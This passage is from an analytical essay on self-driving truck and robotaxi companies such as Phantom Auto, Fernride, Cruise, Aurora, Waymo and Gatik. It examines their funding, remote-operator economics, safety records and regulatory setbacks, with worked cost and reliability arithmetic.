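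Embark, which aimed to remove the driver altogether, told its staff about a week after Locomation failed that it would probably close, so Locomation's failure does not by itself show that investors had rejected a cautious design. Mobility Engineering's *Autonomous Trucking Hits Rocky Road* described the two failures together. Embark's chief executive blamed investors' loss of interest in companies without revenue, which would have hurt Locomation just as much.

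That September, however, a driverless trucking company called Stack AV launched in the same city with backing from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor. Transport Topics' *Driverless Carmakers Are Pivoting to Trucks* put the investment at a reported $1 billion or more, at least nine times what Locomation had ever raised, even by the higher estimate. So at least one very large investor was still willing to fund full automation in 2023. But Stack AV's founders had previously run Argo AI, and SoftBank may have invested more because of them than because the trucks would have no driver.

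Investors gave up on Locomation while its customers were still signed up. The company depended heavily on investors because its product was unfinished. Safety had little to do with this. Locomation kept human drivers in its system to bring a product to market sooner, but the money ran out first.

### How many vehicles one operator must handle

A driver at a desk can switch between vehicles, which a driver in a cab cannot do. The number of vehicles per operator decides whether remote operation saves money. For each hour that a vehicle works, the cost is:

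cost per vehicle-hour = operator's hourly cost / vehicles per operator + equipment cost per vehicle-hour

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver costs $30 an hour, whether in a cab or at a desk, and the extra equipment costs $12 for each hour a vehicle works. The $12 covers cameras, sensors, computers, the data link, the control desk and software.

| Arrangement | Labor per vehicle-hour | Equipment per vehicle-hour | Total |
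|---|---|---|---|
| Driver in the cab | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| One remote operator per vehicle | $30 | $12 | $42 |
| One remote operator for three vehicles | $10 | $12 | $22 |
| One remote operator for ten vehicles | $3 | $12 | $15 |

With one vehicle per operator, the customer pays $12 an hour more than before. The break-even point is 30 / (30 − 12), or about 1.7 vehicles per operator, so the customer starts saving at two. Locomation's relay had one working driver for two trucks, which at these prices would save only $3 per vehicle-hour. If the equipment cost $20 an hour, each operator would have to handle three vehicles to break even. If it cost $30, no number of vehicles would be enough.

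An operator can handle three vehicles only if their requests for help rarely coincide. Suppose each vehicle independently needs a person for 15% of the time. With n vehicles that each need help for a share p of the time, the chance that at least two need it at once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each vehicle needs help 15% of the time, an operator supervising three will have two or more needing help at once about 6% of the time, so a vehicle only occasionally has to wait. Ten such vehicles would need one and a half operators on average, so one person couldn't handle them. To bring the overlap back to about 6%, the engineers would have to cut each vehicle's need for help to 4% of the time.

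A remote-driving product that relies too heavily on people costs more than the driver it replaces, and a rival whose software needs less human help can charge less or keep a larger profit. Firms that sell remote driving therefore keep trying to automate more of the driving, even if they have no objection to human drivers.

However, the pressure weakens as each operator handles more vehicles. Going from one vehicle per operator to three saves $20 per vehicle-hour in labor, and going from three to ten saves another $7. Removing the last operator would save only $3 more. A company whose vehicles need help only 4% of the time could therefore keep a human fallback cheaply for safety reasons. But by then it would have developed most of what a fully driverless system requires, and paid for that work before seeing most of the savings.

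### Phantom Auto: from robotaxis to forklifts

Phantom Auto began in 2017 by selling remote driving to developers of self-driving cars, explicitly as a safety backup for situations their software could not handle, such as roadworks. The company expected remote drivers to help after a car had met such a situation, not to prevent crashes by taking over in a split second. During a Las Vegas technology show in January 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, steered one of its cars through the city's streets. Phantom sent data over several wireless networks at once to reduce delay, and if every connection failed, the car was supposed to stop and turn on its hazard lights.

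Interest grew after an Uber test car killed someone in Arizona in March 2018. Korosec (2018), in *Why Self-Driving Car Companies Are Eyeing This Remote Driving Startup*, reported that Phantom was in talks with Uber and with Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. In April, California began to allow tests without a driver on board if a remote operator monitored the car. The rule was of limited help to Phantom because the operator had to be able to watch the car and communicate with it, but not steer it. Waymo and Cruise already used remote assistance rather than remote driving. Elliot Katz, a Phantom co-founder, argued that remote driving would still be useful when a car would not move.

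Phantom later turned to warehouses and other logistics sites, where customers' staff could remotely operate forklifts, tuggers (small vehicles that pull carts) and trucks. Its sales pitch also changed. Robotics 24/7's *Phantom Auto Gets Investment, Orders for Remote Operations Software for Logistics Vehicles* quoted the company mainly on labor shortages and annual staff turnover, which Phantom said often exceeded 90%. The company said remote driving would let warehouses hire people who lived far away. Katz still mentioned safety, but now as a way to make the jobs more attractive.

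The change brought in money and customers. The logistics companies ArcBest and NFI joined a $42 million investment and ordered thousands of remotely operated forklifts, to be delivered over several years. Both were strategic investors that could use the forklifts themselves.

Even without autonomy, Phantom could have each operator handle somewhat more than one vehicle. Inside Logistics' *Phantom Auto shutting down* described how operators could "teleport" between forklifts with a click, even in different warehouses. If each forklift is busy for only half of each hour, one person might run two. At the invented prices above, that would cost $27 per vehicle-hour, compared with $30 for a driver on each. Hiring remote operators in places with lower wages would save more. But once the operators were fully busy, further savings would have to come from forklifts that could do part of the work themselves.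 Phantom and ArcBest planned to sell remotely operated forklifts with autonomous functions, so they may well have reached the same conclusion.

Phantom Auto shut down in March 2024. It had raised about $95 million and employed more than 100 people, according to CTech's *Remote driving startup Phantom Auto announces closure, lays off over 100 employees*. Hall (2024) reported in *Phantom Auto puts the brakes on its business* that new funding had not arrived. Failory, a newsletter about failed start-ups, said the company depended on outside money to survive and had last raised a round in 2023, for $25 million. Shai Magzimof, the founder and chief executive, blamed "market conditions and insufficient funding".

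Investors were the immediate cause of Phantom's closure, as a funding round fell through while the company still had customers. It worked with four of the 12 largest logistics contractors in the United States, according to Failory. But its order for thousands of forklifts was spread over several years, and the business evidently did not earn enough to carry on without new investment. Phantom is also a weak example of a company that suffered for its caution, because it had offered extra safety to self-driving car developers and then changed to a market where it could sell access to workers.

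### Fernride: yards, ports and then defense

Fernride, a 2019 spin-off from the Technical University of Munich, limited both where its trucks drove and how much they did without human help. It converted yard trucks, which move trailers and containers around factories and ports. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE raises $31 million to scale operations* (2023) gave the example of a truck that carries containers between two halls, one or two kilometers apart, 100 times a day. The trucks drove at no more than about 20 miles per hour. When a truck could not interpret a situation, it stopped and alerted a remote operator, who could steer it. Fernride called this "human-assisted autonomy".

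A truck in a slow-moving yard can usually stop and wait safely, but doing so on a highway would often be dangerous. Keeping its trucks in yards therefore made it much easier for Fernride to rely on remote operators. Many customers also had private 4G or 5G networks, which provided better data links. Hendrik Kramer, the chief executive, hoped to reach public roads within two or three years. But he told Bellan (2023), in *Fernride nudges yard trucks toward full autonomy with $31M in new funds*, that the trucks would then ideally drive 95% to 99% of each journey themselves, because delays on the link would rule out much remote driving.

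In 2023 one operator could handle four trucks, enough for Fernride to more than break even in the invented example. In the Fernride essay *Human-Assisted Autonomy Is the Only Path to Scalable and Reliable Logistics Automation* (2024), Kramer wrote that the software did 80% to 90% of the tasks. If tasks took equal amounts of time, an operator could serve at most five to ten trucks, and fewer when requests overlapped. He argued that full autonomy was impossible to sell at the time because it could not work reliably at many different ports, and adapting it to each one would cost too much.

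The essay presented safety as one benefit among several. Kramer was more emphatic in 2025, when he said Fernride had made safety the foundation of everything from the first day. But Fernride and its backers never planned to keep the human operator as a permanent safeguard. HHLA, a Hamburg port company that was a customer and an investor, called the arrangement a temporary solution in *The road from teleoperation to full automation*. Munich Re Ventures, another investor, backed it as the best route to full autonomy, according to The Next Web's *German startup Fernride bags $50M to make trucking autonomous* (2023).

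Investors liked the plan at first. Fernride raised $31 million in June 2023 and another $19 million that September. It had six trucks and four large customers, including Volkswagen's logistics division and the freight company DB Schenker. It planned to have 20 trucks by the end of the year and eventually 1,000, which was about the number of yard trucks those customers already ran.

The invented prices illustrate the need for scale. With four trucks per operator, the cost is $19.50 per vehicle-hour, a saving of $10.50. A truck that works 4,000 hours a year would save $42,000. Six trucks would save $252,000, which would pay for only a few of Fernride's more than 100 employees even if customers let it keep the whole saving. With 1,000 trucks, the saving would be $42 million a year.

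Fernride grew much more slowly than that. In July 2025, two and a half years into its partnership with HHLA, it had three tractors at HHLA's terminal in Estonia and was only beginning to remove their safety drivers. An outside safety review had made this possible. Fernride (2025) announced that it was the first company to have an autonomous terminal tractor certified under the European Union's machinery rules by TÜV SÜD, a German testing and inspection firm. It said the certificate confirmed that the vehicle, sensors, computers and software met European standards.

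TÜV SÜD, which carried out the inspection, gave a narrower account. It said it had assessed Fernride's safety and cybersecurity concept, including the hazard analysis, the design of the safety functions and the plan for testing them. It called this an intermediate step towards the CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell machinery in the European Union. Driverless trials and a full conformity assessment were still to come. Even so, an independent engineer had checked much of what would go into a safety case, whereas Starsky had only ever been able to show investors its own figures and a self-assessment.

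The approval did not solve Fernride's funding problem. In September 2025 it raised another €18 million, bringing its total to €75 million, but this was another extension of its Series A, which it had not moved beyond in two years. Fernride (2025) said the money would help it expand into military logistics, and cited the TÜV approval as a sign that its technology worked. Investors who wanted defense technology were willing to fund Fernride's software, which suggests that the approval had some value to them, but they were funding it for a different market.

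On December 17 Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, announced it had bought Fernride. The parties did not disclose the price, but Lunden (2025), in *Quantum Systems picks up Fernride to move into autonomous land vehicles*, cited a report in the newspaper Handelsblatt that put it in the "low double digit millions". Investors had valued Fernride at $145 million in September. Lunden also reported that Fernride had run out of money earlier in the year and let half its staff go. If the reported price is right, the sale was a rescue, because it brought in far less than the €75 million investors had put in.

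Lunden pointed to weak funding for European start-ups. Fernride's slow progress in ports probably mattered too. Its customers had not left, and HHLA was still helping it remove the safety drivers, but a handful of trucks could not support a company its size. The product reached the market too slowly, and investors then lost interest in the port business. Little suggests that they objected to the safety work or the human operators, although certification took time and engineers that Fernride could have used elsewhere.

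Kramer joined Quantum Systems, whose co-founder Florian Seibel promised to continue the port business, as Sraders (2025) reported in *Quantum Systems buys autonomous trucking startup Fernride following pivot to defence*. Fernride still planned to keep people overseeing its vehicles, but it no longer restricted where they would work. In September Kramer had told Sraders about carrying ammunition, food and water to the front line, where the route and the data link would be far less dependable than in a fenced yard.

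## Firms that aimed to remove the driver entirely: Embark, TuSimple, Cruise, Aurora and Waymo

Starsky, Peloton, Locomation, Phantom Auto and Fernride had all closed or been sold by the end of 2025. These outcomes count against their designs only if companies with bolder plans did better. Embark, TuSimple, Cruise, Aurora and Waymo all set out to remove the driver completely, and they raised far more money.

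| Company | Money raised | Valuation at listing or best funding round | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embark | More than $430 million | $5 billion (2021) | Sold for about $71 million in 2023 |
| TuSimple | More than $1.6 billion | About $8.5 billion (2021) | Left the stock exchange in 2024 and gave up trucking |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from General Motors, plus outside investors | About $30 billion (2021) | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |
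| Aurora | Roughly $5 billion | About $13 billion (2021) | Still operating |
| Waymo | About $27 billion since 2020, plus Google's earlier spending | $126 billion (2026) | Still operating |

Two of these five firms survive, compared with none of the other five, but this is weak evidence that removing the driver was the better plan. If the design made no difference and exactly two of the ten firms were going to survive, the chance that both would come from this group would be 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%. The ten are also not a random sample. Failure was common whatever the design. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) calls self-driving trucking in the early 2020s "a graveyard of failed startups".

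### Embark and TuSimple

Alex Rodrigues and Brandon Moak founded Embark in 2016. Two years later one of its trucks became the first self-driving truck to cross the United States, with a safety driver on board. Embark went public in November 2021 by merging with a SPAC, and investors valued it at $5 billion on its first day of trading. But many of the SPAC's shareholders had already withdrawn their money, about $300 million in total, according to FreightWaves' *Embark Trucks laying off 70% of employees, winding down business*. That left Embark with $314 million, barely half of what it had expected.

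The share price then fell below $1, and in August 2022 Embark combined every 20 shares into one to stay listed on Nasdaq. That December it delivered a truck to the carrier Knight-Swift, whose own employees rode along as safety monitors. Three months later Embark laid off 70% of its staff. Rodrigues blamed delays at the truck makers as well as the financial markets. Embark had decided to sell software that would work on any manufacturer's truck, while Aurora and other rivals formed partnerships with particular manufacturers. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told FreightWaves that a developer needs at least one such partner to get beyond a few prototypes.

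Applied Intuition, which sells software tools to developers of autonomous vehicles, bought Embark in 2023 for about $71 million. That was 1.4% of Embark's valuation on its first day of trading and about a sixth of the money it had raised. Embark never ran a commercial service without a safety driver. Investors had put more than 20 times as much into Embark as into Starsky, which had already run a truck on an open highway with nobody aboard. They were evidently paying for the size of Embark's plan, and they lost most of their money when the market fell.

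TuSimple got further. It sold shares at $40 each in April 2021, and they rose above $70 that summer. In December it ran a truck about 80 miles between Tucson and Phoenix with nobody aboard, although one car scouted the road several miles ahead and others followed.

On April 6, 2022, one of TuSimple's trucks was driving itself on a highway near Tucson, with a safety driver and an engineer in the cab, when it swerved left across the road and hit a concrete barrier. Nobody was seriously hurt. The software had carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old, after someone switched the system on before it had restarted properly. TuSimple called this human error. Outside engineers objected that a truck should discard a command within a fraction of a second, and that no mistake by the person in the cab should be able to make it carry out an old one. Their objection is convincing,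 because a safety driver is there to catch the software's mistakes, and this software let a small mistake by a person cause a crash.

Federal regulators investigated the crash, but other problems also contributed to TuSimple's decline. At the end of October the board dismissed the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, after an inquiry into the company's dealings with Hydron, a Chinese-backed truck start-up. The shares lost almost half their value in a day. In December the truck maker Navistar ended its agreement to build self-driving trucks with TuSimple. TuSimple left the Nasdaq in early 2024, when its shares were worth less than $1, and later moved into video games and animation under the name CreateAI.

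TuSimple still had hundreds of millions of dollars when it gave up, whereas most failed autonomy firms run out of cash. But it had lost its manufacturing partner, its founder and the confidence of its shareholders. The crash gave regulators and customers a reason to doubt the technology, but the dispute over Hydron probably did more damage, and the dispute had nothing to do with how cautiously TuSimple ran its trucks.

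### Cruise

Safety played a much larger part in the end of Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors bought in 2016. Honda, SoftBank, Microsoft and Walmart also invested, and a funding round in 2021 valued it at about $30 billion. That year, General Motors told investors Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and the company was starting up in several other cities.

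On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran into her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact, but here the car was safest where it was, and the maneuver caused much of the harm. A person in the driver's seat would probably have stayed put, knowing that someone was under the car.

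Cruise made its position worse the next day, when its staff showed officials a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging. A poor internet connection may have kept some of the officials from seeing it. On October 24 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, judging the cars unsafe and accusing Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December.

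General Motors first replaced Cruise's managers and slowly resumed testing with safety drivers. In December 2024 it announced that it would stop funding robotaxi work and move the engineers to driver assistance for its own cars, citing the time and money needed to build up the business and the growing competition. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

The official reasons were commercial, and the business was weak. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise had employed about one and a half operations staff for every car. A taxi with one driver on each of two shifts needs only slightly more people, so Cruise was far from saving on labor. But the crash had also set Cruise back more than a year, while Waymo expanded in the same city. General Motors might have kept funding Cruise if it had still been carrying passengers, so the commercial explanation partly depends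 on the safety failure. Of these five companies, Cruise offers the best evidence that investors can lose large sums because a developer expanded too quickly and was not candid with its regulator.

### Aurora's delays and its observers

Aurora took longer than it had promised and still kept its investors. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, founded it in 2017 with two other engineers. When it merged with a SPAC in 2021, it planned to start driverless trucking in late 2023. By November 2022 it had moved the target to the end of 2024. According to The Robot Report, it was still promising that date in August 2024, when it sold another $483 million of shares on top of the $1 billion it already had. That autumn it postponed the launch again, to April 2025, and said it would begin with a single truck, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation (AUR) Q3 2024 earnings summary*.

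Aurora had said it would not launch until it finished its safety case, and it kept to that. This is some evidence that it delayed for safety, although a safety case can also be late because the software is late. Either way, investors kept funding it. Aurora had about $1.5 billion after the August sale and expected to use at least $175 million a quarter, so it should have had around $100 million left after the eight quarters to June 2026. It had almost $1.2 billion, so it must have raised about $1.1 billion more, most of it probably after the last postponement.

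Aurora ran its first driverless trips, between Dallas and Houston, in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later Paccar, which makes the Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks that Aurora was using, asked it to put observers back in the cabs because the trucks contained prototype parts. Urmson replied that Aurora did not need an observer to operate safely, but agreed. The observers sat in the driver's seat but did not drive. Aurora still called the trips driverless, though strictly they no longer were, because the observer could take over. Paying someone to sit in every truck also removed the saving on wages that Aurora's business depends on.

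Aurora got around the request by changing trucks. In late 2025 it was planning a new fleet that could run without what FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* called a "partner-requested observer". According to TTNews' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*, it bought tractors from another manufacturer, International, and was due to start running them with nobody in the cab in the second quarter of 2026. The tractors arrived in July, the same month that Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, repeated that Paccar would not take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet. Paccar, as a supplier, had imposed this limit, and Aurora dropped it as soon as it could. Investors kept funding Aurora while the limit was in force, but they had good reason to expect it to be temporary.

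Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. That is far too few to establish how safe its trucks are. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly one fatal crash for every 60 million miles. By the 3/n rule that applied to Starsky's test trips, a company would need about 180 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that its rate is lower. Until then, anyone judging Aurora's safety has to rely on simulation, track tests and the reasoning in its safety case.

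### Aurora's runway and what it would take to break even

In the second quarter of 2026 Aurora earned $2 million and lost $270 million, compared with a loss of $201 million a year earlier. Research and development alone cost $211 million, according to TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. The cash position was better than the loss suggests, because part of a loss usually consists of costs such as employee shares that use no cash. Aurora's operations used $225 million in the quarter, and it held almost $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). The $225 million is already net of revenue, so the runway is:

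$1,200 million / $225 million per quarter = 5.3 quarters, or 16 months

At that rate the money would last until about the end of October 2027. Aurora said only that it had enough for at least 12 months, a reasonable caution because it was buying trucks as well as paying its engineers. If it used $275 million a quarter, the money would last 13 months. Higher sales would not help much in the short term. Aurora expected revenue of $8 million in the last quarter of 2026, and an extra $6 million a quarter would add less than two weeks.

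Aurora planned to grow from 25 trucks in July 2026 to about 200 by the end of the year, with revenue running at about $80 million a year, or $400,000 per truck. It charges at least $2 a mile when it hauls the freight itself, so each truck would have to cover up to 200,000 miles a year, or nearly 550 miles every day. A human driver could not legally keep that up, which is the main commercial argument for removing the driver.

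Starting in 2027, Aurora wants customers to buy the trucks and pay it at least $0.85 a mile for the driving. At that minimum, a truck driven 200,000 miles a year would bring in $170,000. Aurora's operations use about $900 million a year, so it would need about 5,300 trucks to cover its present spending, even if running them cost nothing. Roush, the engineering firm that converts the trucks, aimed to be converting 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). The carrier Hirschbach plans to take 500 in 2027 and 2028, but under a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not a firm order.

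In October Aurora forecast that revenue in 2027 would be 150% higher than in late 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). If the forecast starts from the $80 million annual rate, revenue in 2027 would be $200 million, less than a quarter of what the company now uses in a year. Aurora will therefore almost certainly have to raise money again before it can support itself. It will also have competition on the highway, since Kodiak planned to begin driverless long-distance service by the end of 2026 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

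Aurora's shares were worth $6.15 in August 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *AUR Archives*. Investors in its SPAC had paid $10 a share, so those who still held their shares had lost nearly 40%, even though Aurora had done what Embark and TuSimple could not. Aurora could still sell new shares at that price, which has kept it in business.

### People who stop paying attention

Google, where Urmson had worked, could have sold driver assistance years before it had a driverless car. In the early 2010s it had a system that could drive on freeways while a person supervised, and it lent cars to employees to try. It told them that the system was a prototype, that they had to watch the road at all times, and that cameras would film them. They were careful at first, but soon trusted the car too much. One man turned around at 65 miles per hour to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone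 with. Others put on makeup, and one fell asleep. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that such drivers found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them. Google dropped the product and decided to build only cars that would not need a driver.

Better software can make this problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and that an alert driver fails to correct one mistake in 1,000. There is then one crash every million miles. The engineers improve the software until it makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles. The driver has so little to do that he now misses one mistake in 20:

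10,000 miles × 20 = one crash every 200,000 miles

The car is five times more dangerous even though the software is ten times better. It becomes safe again only when the software can make up for the driver's lapses, and by then the driver is adding little.

Google never published crash rates from the trial, and its successor, Waymo, benefits from the belief that driver assistance is a dead end. But other evidence also suggests that people stop paying attention when they supervise a car that drives itself. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at her phone. Carmakers have since added cameras that track the driver's eyes and sound an alarm when the driver looks away from the road. These make it harder to fall asleep unnoticed, but a driver can face forward and still be thinking about something else.

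A human fallback is dangerous when the person must react within seconds after a long period with nothing to do. Fernride's yard trucks stopped and waited for their remote operator, so a distracted operator would cause delays but seldom hurt anyone. On a freeway, a human fallback may be more dangerous than a system that can stop safely by itself.

At level 3, drivers can look away until the system signals them to take over, but taking over is harder for a driver who has been reading. With ten seconds' notice at 60 miles per hour, the car travels nearly 270 meters before the driver has to be in control, and the software must handle everything on that stretch. The carmaker therefore has to build much of a level 4 system, but can promise the customer only a short rest.

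Several carmakers have recently given up on level 3 systems. Stellantis shelved its system in 2025, and Mercedes-Benz, which had been the first to sell one in the United States, left it out of the revised S-Class in early 2026. TechInsights' *Level 4 Start-Up Funding Contrasts with OEMs Pulling Out of Level 3* (2026) attributes the retreat to liability and limited demand. The Mercedes system worked mostly in slow freeway traffic, so customers were paying a lot for a feature they could rarely use. These reasons are mainly commercial and do not prove that level 3 was dangerous, but liability is related to safety. A manufacturer that tells customers they can look away can expect to pay for crashes that happen while they do, and it will argue with them over who is responsible for any crash during a handover.

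Meanwhile, investors were funding companies that aimed to remove the driver. TechInsights contrasts the carmakers' retreat with billion-dollar funding rounds for Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, and Wayve, a British company that develops driving software for carmakers. Some of these investors may believe that driverless vehicles are safer, but they also expect them to be worth much more.

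### Waymo's narrow domain

Google's self-driving project became Waymo, a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2016. Waymo has been as ambitious as any rival about removing the driver, but it has limited where its cars may go more strictly than most. It opened its first fully driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is dry, and then added one city at a time. In 2023 it shelved its trucking program to focus on taxis.

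Waymo began carrying its own employees on freeways without a driver in January 2024, but did not offer freeway trips to the public until November 2025. During those 22 months, it had software that could drive on freeways and passengers who wanted quicker trips, so engineering alone is a less likely reason for the limit. A year later, it allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

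Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, by Waymo's figures, its driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes. The first figure covers more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune. That is enough for a meaningful comparison of injuries, which are fairly common, but barely enough for deaths. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause only about three over the same distance. Waymo also did the analysis itself. Most of the miles must have been on city streets, since its freeway service was so new, so the overall figures could hide a poor record on freeways.

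Waymo's cars had trouble with freeway roadworks. In May 2026 the company paused freeway trips, and in June it filed a recall report that described more than a dozen cases of cars driving into closed work zones. It resumed freeway trips later that year. On November 5 three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

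On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from "operating or testing its driverless vehicles on all California freeways", according to a spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). The department considered the cars an imminent hazard because Waymo's earlier corrections had not stopped them from entering work zones. It wants proof that the cars can recognize work zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them return, and has set no date.

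Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The pause outside California was at least partly voluntary, unlike the ban in the state. Waymo may have wanted to prevent crashes, or to keep other states from issuing similar orders. It had introduced freeway service carefully, but not carefully enough, since the cars had the same fault in November as in May.

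The same department had suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, whereas Waymo lost only its freeway service. No one had been hurt this time, and the department did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything. Waymo had built its business on city streets, which also helped because the department could stop the dangerous part of the service and leave the rest running.

### What Alphabet's money made possible

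Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and had spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, with almost no sales. A start-up with that record would have needed to convince new investors every year or two, and freeway driver assistance would have been an obvious product to show them. Google could drop its nearly finished version and start on a much harder product because nobody outside the company had to approve the decision. No start-up in this comparison has given up a similar product.

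Waymo first took money from outside investors in 2020, when it raised about $3.2 billion. It raised another $2.5 billion in 2021 and $5.6 billion in 2024. In February 2026 it announced a $16 billion round that valued it at $126 billion. Alphabet provided most of this and kept control. Outside investors were joining a company that already had hundreds of thousands of paying passengers a week and a parent that would probably support it without them. Their investment is weak evidence of whether they would have funded the caution of the first ten years.

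A rich parent company did not guarantee survival. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors gave up on Cruise two years later. One difference between General Motors and Alphabet, Waymo's owner, is how much each could afford to lose. Cruise lost more than $2.5 billion in 2023, equal to about a quarter of General Motors' net profit. Alphabet's "Other Bets", the group of businesses that includes Waymo, lost about $4.4 billion in 2024, less than 5% of Alphabet's net profit. General Motors could also use Cruise's engineers to work on its ordinary cars, an option Alphabet lacks because it has no car business.

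Alphabet's support also makes a safety pause cheaper. When Waymo stopped its freeway trips, it could keep earning on city streets, and its parent could cover the shortfall for as long as the regulator took. Aurora's trucks work mainly on highways, so a similar order would stop nearly all of its commercial service. A three-month halt would cost Aurora only about $2 million in revenue at its mid-2026 sales, but the company would spend another $225 million of its cash in that time.

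## Gatik: short fixed routes between warehouses and shops

Aurora began its driverless service on a long highway between two cities. Gatik, a California company founded in 2017, also wanted to remove the driver, but it started by repeatedly driving the same few miles of ordinary streets for one retailer. Investors have since put close to half a billion dollars into Gatik, but it had loosened nearly all of its original limits by the time it received most of that money.

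### The middle mile

The middle mile is the part of a supply chain between a warehouse or distribution center and a shop. It used to consist mostly of long highway trips. Gatik's *Safety From the Start* (2024) explains that the trips became shorter and more frequent after retailers moved warehouses closer to cities to offer same-day delivery. A truck may now go back and forth between the same two buildings all day.

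A driver costs as much per hour on a seven-mile loop as on an interstate, so short trips do not reduce the saving from removing the driver. In 2020 each of Gatik's trucks typically made 6 to 15 runs a day. Keeping to short routes did shrink the company's market, because it could not serve customers who needed freight moved across the country. Gautam Narang, its chief executive, accepted this at the time. "We're solving the middle mile problem, not the autonomy problem," he told Crowe (2020), in *Gatik turns right on middle-mile approach to autonomy*.

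### How a fixed route reduces the work

The customer decides where a trip starts and ends, and Gatik chooses the roads in between. Its engineers compare the collision risk of possible routes and leave out whatever the software handles badly. Two right turns can replace a left turn across oncoming traffic. A truck can avoid schools, hospitals and fire stations, or run at hours when fewer people are walking and cycling. Taxi passengers might object to such detours, but a grocery delivery can take a longer route as long as it arrives on time.

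Because Gatik's trucks drive fixed routes, its engineers need detailed maps of only those roads, and every trip provides data to keep the maps current. The maps already show the traffic lights, signs and crossings, so the software can focus more on things that move. Gatik's *AI-Driven Autonomy* (2024) says that even these are easier to predict on a road where the company has recorded the traffic for months.

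Testing shrinks as well. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, a piece of guidance for engineers, recommends using the operational design domain to choose test environments and to check whether the data cover the right conditions. A short route makes both lists short. It also produces a lot of evidence about each place on it. By December 2020 Gatik had driven more than 70,000 miles with a safety driver for Walmart's two-mile route in Bentonville, Arkansas, according to Ward (2020), in *Walmart and Gatik Go Driverless in Arkansas and Expand Self-Driving Car Pilot*. That is equivalent to 35,000 one-way trips past the same junctions. If none of them had needed the safety driver, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below:

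3 / 35,000 = about one trip in 11,700

A car that spread 70,000 miles across a whole city would pass most junctions only a few times. But Narang would not tell Crowe how often the safety drivers had intervened, so outsiders cannot calculate how reliably the vehicles drove. Repeating a route also provides little evidence about dangers that aren't specific to it, such as a child running out from between parked cars.

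Fixed routes also shorten the safety case, as with the port truck. Adam Campbell, who works on safety at Gatik, summarized the company's case in slides from 2024. Its main claim, that the vehicles are safe enough for public roads, depends on showing that driverless operation poses no unreasonable risk. To show this, Gatik has to measure the risk adequately and keep the total at or below a target. Engineers can find many of the hazards on a fixed loop by driving it. When Gatik adds a road, it has to deal with the new road's hazards, but its earlier work on braking or sensor faults still counts.

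Fixed routes become a drawback when the company wants to grow. The Wharton professor John Paul MacDuffie pointed out in Knowledge at Wharton's *Driverless Deliveries* that someone has to learn each new operational design domain. Success on a seven-mile loop therefore does not automatically carry over to other towns.

Many other engineers were coming to the same conclusion. *Please Fence Me In* (Costlow, 2020) described design teams that were limiting their vehicles' domains to get them on the road sooner, which is a commercial and engineering motive. Narang gave Crowe a motive that combined safety with ease: "We choose the route that's safest and easiest for the technology."

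### From a safety driver to an empty cab

Gatik started its Walmart service in July 2019 with converted Ford vans. In 2020 it added box trucks 11 to 20 feet long. The trucks kept to the right-hand lane as often as possible, but could change lanes and turn left across traffic when they had to. Every vehicle had a safety driver.

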